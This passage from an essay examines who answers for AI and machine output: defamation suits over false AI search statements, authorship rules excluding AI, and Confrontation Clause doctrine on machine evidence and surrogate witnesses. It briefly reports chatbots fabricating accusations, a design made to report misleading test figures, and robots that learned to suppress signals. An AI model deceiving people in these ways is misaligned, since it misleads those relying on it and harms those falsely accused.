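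Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. Customers cancelled contracts after Google searches returned the claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the claims appeared in search results from Google's AI, Gemini, and that the company tried to correct them with Google's tools but failed. According to Wolf River's complaint, Google cited sources that did not contain the claims. One customer allegedly cancelled a contract worth $150,000.

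Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to send "a written response called an Answer". Despite its name, an Answer is mainly where a defendant admits or denies the claims against it, so a company can comply with a bare denial, much as Air Canada did. Google then tried to move the case to federal court but filed too late, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). As of that ruling, the latest reported, no court had decided whether Google was responsible for the false claims. Wolf River has put its losses as high as $210 million.

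Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements, including false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the issues "mostly" concerned errors by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023". But Starbuck dates all 22 statements to August, September and October 2025. In court, Google did not contend that the statements were true. It argued, among other things, that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received them, and that it had not acted with "actual malice", which US law requires a public figure to prove in a defamation suit. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

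On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage it had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. It took no position on whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, which Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion. According to the complaint, Starbuck publicly asked Google for a correction in December 2023, and a Google employee got in touch the same day. Two months later she wrote that her attempts to help had failed and that she had resigned. Notices from Starbuck also reached Google's legal department on two dates shortly before the 22 statements appeared.

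The case now goes to discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. That gives Starbuck most of what Kun's forum has. He must also identify the people to question, because actual malice has to be "brought home" to those in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. Adams noted that managing such a system is "certainly a team effort" and would not rule out that the team included the legal department. But the questions will mainly concern what these people knew and whether they ignored the warnings. An employee could answer all of them without giving a reason to believe any of the 22 statements. A settlement may also end the questioning early, as one did in August 2025 in Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta.

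A Munich court went further in 2026 and ordered Google to remove statements immediately or pay a fine, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. When users searched for a German publisher's name with the word "scam", Google's AI summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused the publisher with another company. Google argued that it had not adopted third-party content as its own, according to the Australian university UTS (2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court disagreed because the summary had combined material from several sources into an independent answer.

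Removing a statement resembles withdrawing a claim, but a company can do it by filtering out certain outputs, without giving reasons or informing people who have already read the statement. The filter may also miss a reworded version. In the Munich case, a similar summary appeared after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

A filter is an even cruder response when a statement is only partly wrong, because it removes the true part as well. Grybniak has sued Google and X over AI outputs about the SEC case. In one sample, X's chatbot Grok attributed a finding of fraud to both the SEC and a federal court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the part about the SEC is quite true and the part about the court is apparently incorrect. Correcting that sentence means distinguishing an accusation from a ruling. Grybniak alleges that similar outputs continued after both companies had heard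 about the errors.

### How an output arose and whether it is true

Starbuck's complaint also relies on the system's own explanation. It alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about Starbuck. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the system here while arguing that it routinely produced falsehoods. Adams let the allegation stand for now, because it was at least possible that the system could examine its own design.

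That possibility is weak evidence. A language model can generate a confession the same way it generates a false accusation, and Google suggested that leading prompts had produced this one. Engineers who examine the system's training and records could give a better explanation. But even a correct explanation of what caused the statements would not be a reason to think them true.

Causes and reasons are easy to confuse because someone who asks "Why did it say that?" may want either. Suppose Air Canada's engineers had found that their chatbot learned the 90-day rule from another airline's website. That would explain the reply, but Moffatt would still need to know whether Air Canada had such a rule. An employee could have answered that by reading the policy, without knowing how chatbots work.

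Explaining a measurement is often part of justifying it. A laboratory that defends a DNA match has to describe how it handled the sample and how the software compared the profiles, because a reliable process is the main reason to believe the result. But if that description reveals that the sample was contaminated, the laboratory has fully explained the match and still has to withdraw it.

### Authors who must answer

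Editors of research journals have deliberately made answerability a condition of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Under the last condition, they must ensure that someone properly investigates and resolves questions about any part of it. A surgeon who writes a paper with a statistician does not have to be able to defend the statistics without help, but cannot ignore a question about them.

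A language model may draft more of a paper than some of its named authors, but the ICMJE bars AI systems from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position in 2023, adding that AI tools are not legal entities and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The editors treat authorship as a promise to answer for the work as well as a record of who wrote it, so they can exclude a system that wrote most of the words. They record the system's contribution separately by asking the human authors to disclose how they used AI.

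Machine-learning conferences make similar demands, as do preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything they submitted. It warned that it could reject, without review, papers that broke these rules. NeurIPS, another large conference, allowed authors in 2025 to use any tool but held them responsible for all text, figures and references. It also asked them to describe a language model's role if it was an important part of their method.

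The preprint server arXiv does not allow AI tools to be listed as authors. Under its policy, each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. Researchers therefore cannot blame a model for inventing a study that their paper cites, just as lawyers cannot blame one for the contents of filings they sign.

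## Whether machine output counts as a witness's statement

Journal editors require a human author to answer for what an AI system wrote, but US courts often do not. They generally reason that the hearsay rule does not apply if no person made a statement, so a jury may see the output without hearing from anyone who helped produce it.

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as "a person's oral assertion, written assertion, or nonverbal conduct", and counts conduct only if the person meant it as an assertion. Output with no human speaker therefore has no declarant and cannot be hearsay, even if it reads like an accusation. Roth found nothing about machines in the drafters' notes and suspects that the definition was limited to persons more because of tracking dogs. If a bloodhound that tracked a suspect counted as a declarant, courts might have had to exclude the evidence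 of the trail.

### A tack on a map

On a dark night in January 2003, Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the US-Mexico border. Prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He argued that he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents had crossed the border by mistake. One agent testified that she had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. The prosecution also showed a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack, labelled with the same coordinates, clearly north of the border.

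The defence lawyer could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates correctly, but not how the image or the tack was made, because she had made neither. No other witness explained them. Kozinski (2015) wrote the opinion in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether the image and the tack were hearsay.

Kozinski treated the bare satellite image as a photograph, which depicts a scene but asserts nothing. The tack was harder because a labelled marker does make an assertion. A "Starbucks" label next to a building asserts that people can buy a Frappuccino there. If a user had placed the tack by hand and typed the label, the result would have been "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map with the words "hidden treasure". Whoever drew the X would be asserting that the treasure was there, and could be mistaken or lying.

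Google Earth also places a tack automatically when a user types in coordinates. The trial record did not show which method had produced the tack, so the judges typed in the coordinates themselves, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed the original. Although a person had entered the coordinates, the program had worked out where they belonged on the map, so the program had made the assertion. There was therefore no statement under Rule 801, and the court held that without hearsay there was no violation of the right of confrontation.

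Two identical tacks can therefore differ in legal status depending on whether a person or the program placed them. Kozinski accepted that machines may malfunction and people may tamper with them, but left those concerns to authentication, the requirement to show that evidence is what a party claims it is. A Google Earth programmer or a regular user could have testified that the program was reliable, but nobody had to, because Lizarraga-Tirado had objected only on hearsay grounds. The judges' experiment showed how the tack got onto the image, but not whether the program had drawn the border in the right place, which mattered just as much to the defence.

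### A blood test without the technicians

The Ninth Circuit was following an earlier decision by another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. In January 2004 a police officer stopped Dwonne Washington, whose car smelled strongly of the drug PCP. A military laboratory tested Washington's blood with a gas chromatograph, which separates a sample into its component chemicals. Three technicians ran the tests, and the instruments printed about 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, Barry Levine, had not seen the blood or run any of the tests, but he relied on the printouts to testify that it contained PCP and alcohol. Washington argued that Levine was repeating the technicians' statements, and that the technicians should have to face questions.

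In *United States v. Washington*, Niemeyer (2007) rejected this argument for a two-to-one majority. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP. They could only have read the printout, which Levine could read too. The claim about the blood came from the machine, and "[o]nly a person may be a declarant".

Niemeyer also held that the data were not testimonial. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has applied the right of confrontation only to testimonial statements, which are roughly those made to serve as evidence in a prosecution. According to Niemeyer, the printout described the present condition of the blood, not a past event, and the machine could not distinguish a police sample from a hospital sample. This is the weaker part of the opinion. The dissenting judge, Michael, pointed out that the sample came with a police report naming Washington and the offence. Prosecutors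 wanted the result because it showed what had been in Washington's blood while he was driving.

Michael also denied that the machine had worked alone. A technician had to calibrate it, insert a portion of the blood without contaminating it, monitor the test, annotate the results and sign the report. Error or fraud at any of these steps could produce a wrong result. A forensic scientist in West Virginia falsified hundreds of tests between 1979 and 1989. Michael would have attributed output to the machine only when no human helped produce it, as with the transmission details a fax machine adds to a page.

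Niemeyer replied that Washington could have summoned the technicians to ask how they had set up the machines. But this puts the burden on the accused, whereas the right of confrontation requires the prosecution to produce its witnesses.

### From one blood test to a general exception

Roth reports that by the mid-1990s, most federal courts treated all computer records as hearsay and admitted them only under an exception to the rule. One such record, in a robbery case, was a printout from a machine that had measured the lenses of glasses found at the scene. The Fourth Circuit's later approach made it unnecessary to look for an exception.

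*Rise of the Machines* (Sites, 2014) recounts how quickly the principle spread that a machine's raw output is not a witness's statement. In 2008 the Seventh Circuit applied it to readings from instruments that had identified cocaine. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court compared the readings to a patient's blood-sugar levels, reasoning that a physician's diagnosis of diabetes is testimonial but the laboratory's raw results are not. The court then asked, "Yet how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" The Eleventh Circuit applied the same reasoning to telephone records that year. By 2010 a military appeals court was calling the principle "well-settled". Other courts have applied it to DNA results, breath tests, urine tests and an automated message that gave a payphone's number.

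Most courts that considered the question kept this exception even after the Supreme Court ruled that defendants may confront the analysts who write forensic reports. The Supreme Court has not decided how the right of confrontation applies to automated statements, according to Coleman. In a 2011 opinion, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the Court was leaving open the question of "raw data generated by a machine."

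Some judges have resisted the view that machine output is not a witness's statement. In *Young v. United States* (2013), a District of Columbia court called it "too simplistic" to say that DNA profiles and the probability of a chance match were only machine data. Coleman suggests that the court reached this decision because the inputs required human judgement. In California, Justice Goodwin Liu dissented from a ruling that machines cannot be witnesses. He feared that courts were gradually allowing machines to produce evidence out of the defendant's sight, as magistrates once did.

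### How machines go wrong

Roth argues that courts force machine output into three categories that do not fit it. One is hearsay, which treats the programmer or operator as the declarant. But a person who designs a machine to record events has not witnessed those events, and often cannot predict what the machine will report. Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral adviser, who influenced the expert's opinion but does not have to come to court for the expert to testify.

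A machine's match score also differs from physical evidence, such as a bloodstained knife. Jurors can look at the knife and draw their own conclusions, but they can only believe or disbelieve the score.

Courts also treat a program as the method behind a human expert's opinion, so lawyers question the expert and not the program. In a 1976 contract dispute, an inventor's experts relied on a private computer program to show that an anti-skid device could be made fit for sale. The majority thought the other side could question the experts adequately without learning more about the program. The dissenting judge was unwilling to accept a computer's product "as the equivalent of Holy Writ".

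Some machine evidence does not depend on whether the machine is believable. An email program is only a conduit for a person's message, and a magnifying glass is only a tool for the person looking through it. For evidence that does depend on the machine's believability, Roth catalogues the possible errors and their causes.

A machine may report something false because of its design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading figures during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone planning it. In one experiment, robots that needed "food" learned to suppress signals that would have shown other robots where the food was.

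Other outputs are accurate but easy to misunderstand. An eyewitness who is "damn sure" may mean 80 per cent sure, while jurors assume 99. A program that reports the "most likely" cause of death creates the same problem unless its designers disclose how they use the phrase. An operator can also cause a misunderstanding by putting a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct, where it correctly measures the air but gives a misleading idea of how cold the room was. Wear can have a similar effect, as when a failing battery makes the eights on a display look like sixes.

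Errors of analysis have the widest range of causes:

- **Coding mistakes.** A mistake in DNA software used in Queensland, Australia, changed the match statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten.
- **Assumptions.** A breath-test machine uses a fixed ratio to estimate the alcohol in a person's blood from the alcohol in their breath. Some defence experts say that the true ratio varies considerably between people.
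- **Learning from too few examples.** Roth imagines a surveillance system that has learned from three hundred street encounters that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal.
- **Bad inputs.** If a suspect has just vomited, a breath test may measure alcohol left in the mouth. Police databases have reported warrants that were no longer in force because nobody had removed them.
- **Malfunction.** An expert in a Minnesota case testified that a change in voltage could make a breath-test machine give a wrong reading.

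Roth's best evidence that such outputs resemble opinions is a murder case from Potsdam, New York, in which two programs contradicted each other about the same DNA data, as experts often do and physical objects do not. In 2011 someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy, and investigators found a mixture of DNA under his fingernail. They suspected Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. One program, TrueAllele, found no statistical support for a match with Hillary. A new district attorney then had the data analysed with STRmix, which produced a figure of 300,000 in favour of a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that generated the data had not completed the required validation, and Hillary was acquitted.

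Roth proposes ways to test machines rather than extending the hearsay rule to them, since an oath would not reveal a coding mistake. But Roth argues that some machines could be "witnesses against" a defendant under the Constitution, especially when the state relies on private software built for litigation. The right of confrontation developed partly in response to officials who questioned witnesses in private and presented the written answers at trial. Roth thinks software can similarly let the state accuse someone without any person taking responsibility for the accusation.

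### The dispute over calling it testimony

Some scholars think this goes too far. Coleman cites the legal scholar Sherman Clark, who warned in 2024 that it would be a "mistake" to "define what . . . algorithms do as testimony". The philosophy of assertion offers one argument for his position. If testifying means taking responsibility for a claim, and Sparrow and Flenady are right that machines cannot do this, then machine output is not testimony. Treating the machine as the witness could also hurt defendants, because a prosecutor might offer the defence access to the machine or its code and say that this satisfies the right of confrontation. But refusing to call the output testimony does not give defendants anyone to question either, so scholars who refuse need another rule that does.

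Coleman argues that a machine that replaces a human analyst should have the same legal status as the analyst. Courts already treat analysts' reports as testimonial when the analysts relied on instruments. If a laboratory replaces its analyst with software that writes an equivalent report for the same prosecution, the defendant faces the same accusation but loses the right to question an accuser. The police also have a reason to automate more of their work. Coleman thinks the result is just as harmful if nobody intended it.

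He compares such reports to the evidence in Sir Walter Raleigh's treason trial. Prosecutors read out accusations by Lord Cobham, Raleigh's alleged accomplice, and the judges refused Raleigh's demand that Cobham repeat them in person.

The obvious objection to counting machine output as a witness's statement is that the Constitution uses the word "witnesses" and Rule 801 the word "person". Coleman replies that a rule of evidence cannot limit a constitutional right, so Rule 801 does not settle the matter. Niemeyer's opinion is weak on this point, because he acknowledged in a footnote that the hearsay rules do not formally define the scope of the right but adopted their definition as "uncontroversial". Coleman also notes that the 1828 dictionary the Supreme Court used to define "witness" includes the meaning "[t]hat which furnishes evidence or proof". That meaning is too broad to help much,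 since it would also cover physical evidence such as a bloodstained knife.

Inheritance also requires a human predecessor, and it is not always clear that there was one. Sites quotes a New Mexico trial judge's recollection that before breath and blood tests, prosecutors "just brought in the cop", who said the defendant had been drunk. A breath test replaces that opinion in one sense, but it also supplies a number that no officer could have given. Coleman also argues that an automated report can be testimonial because its main purpose is to provide evidence for a prosecution, a test that applies whether or not a human once did the work.

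### Four outputs

The table applies these views to four kinds of output. Clark's warning would rule out calling any of them testimony. Roth wrote before language models could draft police reports, so the last entry in the Roth column extends the argument to a new case.

| Output | Machine-data exception | Roth | Coleman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath-test reading | Not a person's statement | A claim whose value depends on the machine's credibility | Possibly part of the operator's own assertion, like a radar-gun reading |
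| DNA likelihood ratio | Not a person's statement, though *Young* casts doubt on this where human judgement shaped it | A claim, with a strong case for confrontation if the software is private and built for litigation | Testimonial if it replaces an analyst's conclusion |
| Facial recognition match | Not a person's statement if fully automated | A claim, with a case for confrontation if the state uses it to accuse someone | Testimonial if its main purpose is to provide evidence, but perhaps not if police are responding to an emergency |
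| Language model's narrative report | Not a person's statement where no person wrote or adopted the words | Partly a conduit for what people said and partly the model's own claims | Testimonial if it does the job of an analyst's or officer's formal report |

Human input complicates every row. With a breath test, the human part is fairly easy to separate, because the officer can testify about how long they waited before the test and the defence can question them about it.

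A DNA likelihood ratio is harder to divide between machine and analyst. It compares how probable the DNA data are if the defendant contributed with how probable they are if a stranger did. Someone has to decide which data are genetic signal and which are noise, and which population to use to estimate how rare a profile is. The maker of TrueAllele told the FBI that some competing programs give different answers depending on the analyst's settings. Niemeyer argued that the technicians could neither confirm nor deny what the machine reported. An analyst who chose the settings may be unable to confirm the final number, but can defend or withdraw the choices that helped produce it.

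When facial recognition software returns several candidates and an examiner chooses one, the match is at least partly the examiner's assertion. A 2022 Fourth Circuit case, summarised by Dixon of the University of North Carolina, suggests that even a small, mechanical step by a human can matter. An officer checked images on a phone against known images of child sexual abuse by comparing hash values, which are short codes computed from files. The court held that most of the phone's data were not testimonial, but that the report's description of the images as probable child pornography was. If software had compared the codes without the officer, prosecutors could have argued that the same description was only machine data.

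Sites would decide such cases by the degree and nature of the operator's control over the machine. He admits that this would leave defendants unable to question the operators of many modern machines, which he finds troubling.

A language model's report can mix people's statements with claims that no person has made. Suppose a model drafts a police report from the sound recorded by an officer's body camera. If the report quotes a bystander, the bystander is the declarant and the hearsay rule applies. If the model adds that the suspect "appeared nervous", no person has asserted this until an officer adopts it. Until that happens, Rule 801, read literally, would restrict the bystander's remark but not the model's addition, even though the addition doesn't come from anyone's observation.

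## Which human the accused may question

An analyst who signs a forensic report makes a statement that the defence can challenge. The prosecution may want to call someone else to testify, because the analyst has left the laboratory or because several people shared the work. Since 2004 the US Supreme Court has decided a series of cases about who must testify. All of them concerned statements by people, but they also affect what a laboratory gains by giving the work to machines.

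### From a recorded statement to a laboratory report

The series begins with *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia, and claimed self-defence. Sylvia had seen the fight, and her recorded statement to the police arguably undermined his claim. State law generally barred her from testifying without her husband's consent, so prosecutors played the recording to the jury. The state's highest court allowed this because it considered the statement reliable.

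The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A 1980 decision had let judges admit an absent witness's statement if they found it reliable enough. *Crawford* changed this, as Justice Elena Kagan recalls in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the most recent case in the series. Courts must now assess reliability "by testing in the crucible of cross-examination", however trustworthy a judge thinks the statement is. The prosecution may use an absent witness's testimonial statement to prove that its contents are true only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to question them.

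*Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) extended the rule to laboratories. Prosecutors had proved that a powder was cocaine by submitting sworn certificates from the analysts, who did not testify. Massachusetts argued that "neutral, scientific testing" deserved different treatment. The Court disagreed, because analysts can make mistakes or manipulate results. A defence lawyer could have asked which tests the analysts ran, how often those tests go wrong, and whether the analysts had the skill to interpret them.

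In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the analyst who certified the defendant's blood-alcohol level was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial. Prosecutors instead called a colleague as a surrogate witness, someone who testifies to an absent person's results. He had similar qualifications and understood the test, but had neither performed nor watched this one. The Court held that he was not an adequate replacement because he could not describe what the first analyst had seen or done, reveal that analyst's "lapses or lies", or tell the jury whether misconduct was the reason for the leave.

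*Williams v. Illinois* (2012) made the rule much less clear. A private laboratory had produced a DNA profile from a rape victim's swabs. A state analyst, Sandra Lambatos, matched it to Sandy Williams in a police database. She testified, but nobody from the private laboratory did, and Lambatos did not know whether the profile had come from those swabs. The Illinois courts reasoned that she had repeated the laboratory's finding only to explain the basis of her own opinion, not to prove the finding true.

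Four justices accepted that reasoning and five rejected it. But one of the five, Justice Clarence Thomas, voted to uphold the conviction because he thought the laboratory's report was too informal to be testimonial. Williams therefore lost, even though most of the Court had rejected the reasoning used against him in Illinois. For the next twelve years, some state courts followed the four justices and others followed the five.

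### A substitute in Arizona

In December 2019, police searching a property in Yuma County, Arizona, found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state laboratory, tested eight items, wrote detailed notes and signed a report that identified methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. She left the laboratory before the trial for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial, prosecutors replaced her as a witness with Greggory Longoni, who had not worked on the case. They told the court that he would give "an independent opinion" and that he "is expected to have the same conclusion".

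Longoni read from Rast's records to tell the jury which tests Rast had used on each item and that she had run a "blank", a check for contamination in the equipment. He then gave his own opinion on four of the items and agreed with Rast on all four.

Kagan reasoned that Longoni's opinion would have been worthless if Rast had made up her results. The jury could accept his opinion only by accepting that she had run the tests and got the results she wrote down. The prosecution had therefore used her statements to prove that they were true, which made them hearsay. Longoni had become Rast's "mouthpiece", and Smith could not question Rast.

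All nine justices voted to set aside the Arizona decision, but Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, rejected Kagan's reasoning. Alito pointed out that experts constantly rely on other people's data, and thought a judge could tell jurors to use such data only to evaluate the expert's opinion. In his view, Longoni's mistake was to vouch for things he did not know.

Under Kagan's opinion, a surrogate witness like Longoni may still describe how the laboratory normally operates or explain what accreditation requires. The witness may also answer a hypothetical question, such as what a powder would be if certain tests had given certain results, but the prosecution then has to prove those results in some other way.

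The Court did not decide whether Rast's notes and report were testimonial, and returned that question to the Arizona courts. Kagan suggested that analysts may write some records mainly for accreditation, for quality control or as reminders to themselves, and that these would not be testimonial. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *Smith v. Arizona*, warns lower courts not to interpret this suggestion too broadly. It argues that Rast's notes were clearly testimonial, since she would not have made them without the coming trial.

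Two other open questions matter more for automated laboratories. Longoni had no earlier connection to the case, so the Court did not have to decide whether a colleague who had reviewed Rast's work could have testified in her place. Rast had recorded her own observations, so the Court did not consider a witness who relies only on a machine's output.

### State courts after *Smith*

In Massachusetts, laboratory analyst Kimberly Dunlap tested orange strips that a lawyer, Elana Gordon, had allegedly passed to a prisoner, and concluded that they contained the opioid medication Suboxone. Law360's *Prosecutors, Defense Face Confrontation Crisis After Smith* (2025) recounts that Dunlap had left by the time of the trial three years later, and that a supervisor testified after thoroughly reviewing her work. The jury convicted Gordon.

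In September 2025, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court overturned the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Elana Gordon*. Justice Wendlandt called the substitute's opinion only "ostensibly independent", since Dunlap alone had done the testing. The state's *Guide to Evidence* now summarises the decision as a rule that an expert opinion "dependent on testimonial hearsay" violates a criminal defendant's rights. Such an opinion is therefore inadmissible, even if the expert never mentions the absent analyst's notes.

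Ben Golden, a law professor who helped write a brief in the case, thinks this goes further than *Smith* requires. He told Law360 that an expert should be able to give an opinion that relies on an absent analyst's statements, as long as the expert does not repeat them when questioned by the prosecution. According to New England Law Boston, where he teaches, Golden agrees that the supervisor was wrong to tell the jury what was in Dunlap's notes, but thinks state evidence law already prohibited that.

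Under Golden's compromise, the expert could say that a powder is cocaine but could not explain why. Jurors might well distrust such a witness, and the defence could exploit the missing explanation. But the opinion would still depend on work that nobody in the courtroom had done, which troubled the Supreme Court in *Smith*. The Massachusetts rule follows the Court's reasoning more closely.

Maine's highest court reached a similar result in *State of Maine v. Rochelle Gleason* (Mead, 2025). The court considered a toxicologist's opinion that relied on tests other people had performed, and vacated a conviction for supplying a drug that caused a death.

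In North Carolina, whether the accused may question an analyst can depend on whether the court attributes a result to the analyst or to a machine. In 2025 the state's supreme court held in *State v. Lester* that data from an automatic process are neither testimonial nor hearsay. The case was about phone records, but the court gave a gas chromatograph's analysis of blood as another example. NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) describes three later decisions, issued within a month of one another.

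In *State v. Phillips*, a nurse had reviewed and signed a colleague's report on a sexual assault victim. The court let the nurse testify, based on the report's photographs, that someone had strangled the victim. It reasoned that the nurse could examine the photographs herself. It added that drug and DNA tests are different because their accuracy depends on whether the absent analyst performed them correctly.

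In *State v. Wise*, another panel of the same court allowed a supervising analyst to interpret toxicology results from tests that a colleague had run. It reasoned that the instruments produced the values and that the supervisor interpreted them by reviewing, approving and certifying the report. On this view no witness was absent, because the only person who had made a claim about the victims' blood was in court.

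*State v. Holt* reached the opposite result. The witness had reviewed a colleague's data, analysed the instrument's output and done his own calculations, which also gave a blood-alcohol level of 0.15. But he agreed at trial that clotting, fermentation, leaks or bubbles could have spoiled the test, and that he had not been able to check for them. The court held that the trial judge should have excluded his testimony, because the defendant could not question the person who had handled the blood about such errors. In June 2026 the state's supreme court temporarily stayed the decision.

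*Holt* gives a better account of what the defendant lost. An instrument can correctly measure a spoiled sample, and recalculating the result won't reveal that the sample was spoiled. But as NC Criminal Law notes, the court did not identify any statement by the absent analyst that the witness had passed on. Under *Smith*, a defendant has to point to such a statement, and there may not be one when an analyst does something wrong without saying so and a machine prints a number.

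Courts in other states have divided in similar ways. Sharp's *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* collects several examples from laboratories that split the work among many people. A Minnesota court accepted a DNA reviewer because she had independently reviewed the machine-generated profiles and so was "directly involved". An Ohio court rejected two analysts who had drawn the final conclusions without being in the laboratory where the testing took place. A Texas court accepted an analyst who had drawn his own conclusions from a colleague's data, at a company with more than 200 scientists. A Michigan appeals court sent a case back because it could not tell what the parties meant by "raw data".

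Sharp criticises the Minnesota decision, arguing that a reviewer cannot tell from a colleague's records whether the colleague really followed the procedure. The same objection applies to the Texas decision. But not every court has accepted it. Denning (2025) explains that in *State v. Tate* a North Carolina court let an expert compare a defendant's DNA with a profile from an outside laboratory, much as Lambatos had done in Illinois.

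### Fewer people to call

Together, these rulings give laboratories a reason to automate. Prosecutors told the Supreme Court in *Smith* that between fourteen and thirty people may work on a single case when a laboratory divides up the tasks. If each of them writes something testimonial and the prosecution relies on it, the defendant may have a right to question every one. That would be a considerable burden, because analysts cannot test samples while they wait in a courthouse, and the average US drug laboratory had a backlog of 1,862 cases in 2019.

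Suppose a laboratory with fourteen people replaces four of them with a robot that moves and measures the samples. Under decisions like *Lester*, the robot's output needs no witness, so the prosecution has at most ten people to produce. If software also interprets the data and writes the report, the prosecution may have nobody to produce.

The incentive is probably weaker in practice than this arithmetic suggests. The Supreme Court has never required prosecutors to call everyone who touched the evidence, defendants often agree not to contest a laboratory result, and most cases never reach a trial. Laboratories also automate to save time and money, and Coleman doesn't show that any laboratory has automated to avoid questioning. But the incentive clearly favors automation, because *Smith* made it harder for prosecutors to rely on human analysts, and the exception for machine data spares machines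 that burden.

Machines may also reduce some of the risks that people bring. Sharp mentions a state chemist in Massachusetts who routinely falsified results, which led to the dismissal of nearly 20,000 drug cases. A robot would not have invented results to finish the work faster, but someone can configure it badly, and under the present rules the defence may have nobody to question about that.

### The closest adequate human

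Coleman would remove the incentive by making the prosecution produce a human for every machine-generated testimonial statement. If no suitable person exists, the court would have to exclude the statement. Coleman calls the required person a proximate witness, the adequate human closest to the system. A complicated process may need more than one such witness.

Judges would choose the witness by considering four principles:

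- **Involvement** is the part the person played in creating or operating the system, or in producing the evidence in this case. It discourages laboratories from employing professional witnesses who know nothing about the case.
- **Knowledge** covers the technology, the laboratory's procedures and similar tests. The witness should be able to explain how the process works and how often it goes wrong.
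- **Representativeness** is how much of the process the person can speak for. Someone who watched the samples enter the machine, monitored the analysis and reviewed the report is better than someone who did only one of these.
- **Responsibility** means responsibility for the process, the people involved and the evidence in the case. It need not be legal liability.

These principles determine who must appear for questioning once the right of confrontation applies, not whether it applies. Coleman prefers them to a single fixed rule because technologies differ. Courts could still adopt a usual witness for each technology, give some principles more weight than others, or require at least one witness to satisfy all four.

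For the automated DNA laboratory, Coleman suggests having an analyst check the report after the language model drafts it. The analyst would either reject the result or adopt it as the laboratory's work, and would then be responsible for it. The analyst must have the time, support, information, willingness and authority to overrule the machine. "Rubber stamping" would not count. If the case went to trial, the prosecution would have to call this analyst.

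This analyst is much like the reviewer in *Holt*, who studied the data and signed the report but had not seen the blood. Coleman answers that a surrogate witness is a second-best substitute for someone the prosecution could in theory have called, whereas a proximate witness is meant to be the best human available. A colleague had handled the sample in *Holt*, but nobody had done so in Coleman's laboratory.

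That distinction is fair to a prosecutor, who cannot produce a witness who does not exist. It is less comforting to a defendant, because a reviewer who would be an inadequate witness for an ordinary laboratory might be adequate for an automated one, despite knowing no more. Some of the incentive would also remain, since a laboratory that replaced fourteen people with machines and one careful reviewer would have one witness to send instead of as many as fourteen.

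Coleman also relies on the Supreme Court's view that cross-examination must be effective but need not be perfect. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the victim of a beating had identified his attacker but could no longer remember seeing him. The Court held that the defendant had been able to confront him adequately. Coleman says a proximate witness who cannot answer every question is arguably no worse than that victim. But the victim in *Owens* had made the accusation himself, so his poor memory was a reason to doubt it, whereas a reviewer's ignorance of how a robot handled a swab gives no reason to trust or doubt the swab.

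Prosecutors would not need a proximate witness in every case. In many states, prosecutors who give notice that they intend to use a forensic report can submit it without a witness unless the defendant objects in time. A laboratory could also run its tests without planning for a witness, then repeat them with someone watching in the few cases where the defendant insists on one. Coleman thinks automation would make retesting fairly easy if enough of the sample remains.

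### Candidates in the automated laboratory

Coleman mentions several possible witnesses for the DNA case but does not compare them all. The table applies the four principles to the people behind a forensic report. The maintainer takes the operator's place, and the reviewer is the analyst Coleman would add.

| Candidate | Involvement | Knowledge | Representativeness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
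| Developer | Built the software; no part in this case | The method, not the swab | One program in a longer process | The design |
| Validator | Tested the system; no part in this case | Error rates and limits | The process in general | The validation |
| Maintainer | Closest to the physical run | Faults, repairs and settings | Handling, not interpretation | The equipment |
| Reviewer | Checked this result after the machines finished | The data and the conclusion | Good if they also monitored earlier steps | The result they adopted |
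| Signer who did not review | A signature | Perhaps only the report's contents | Poor | Formal only |
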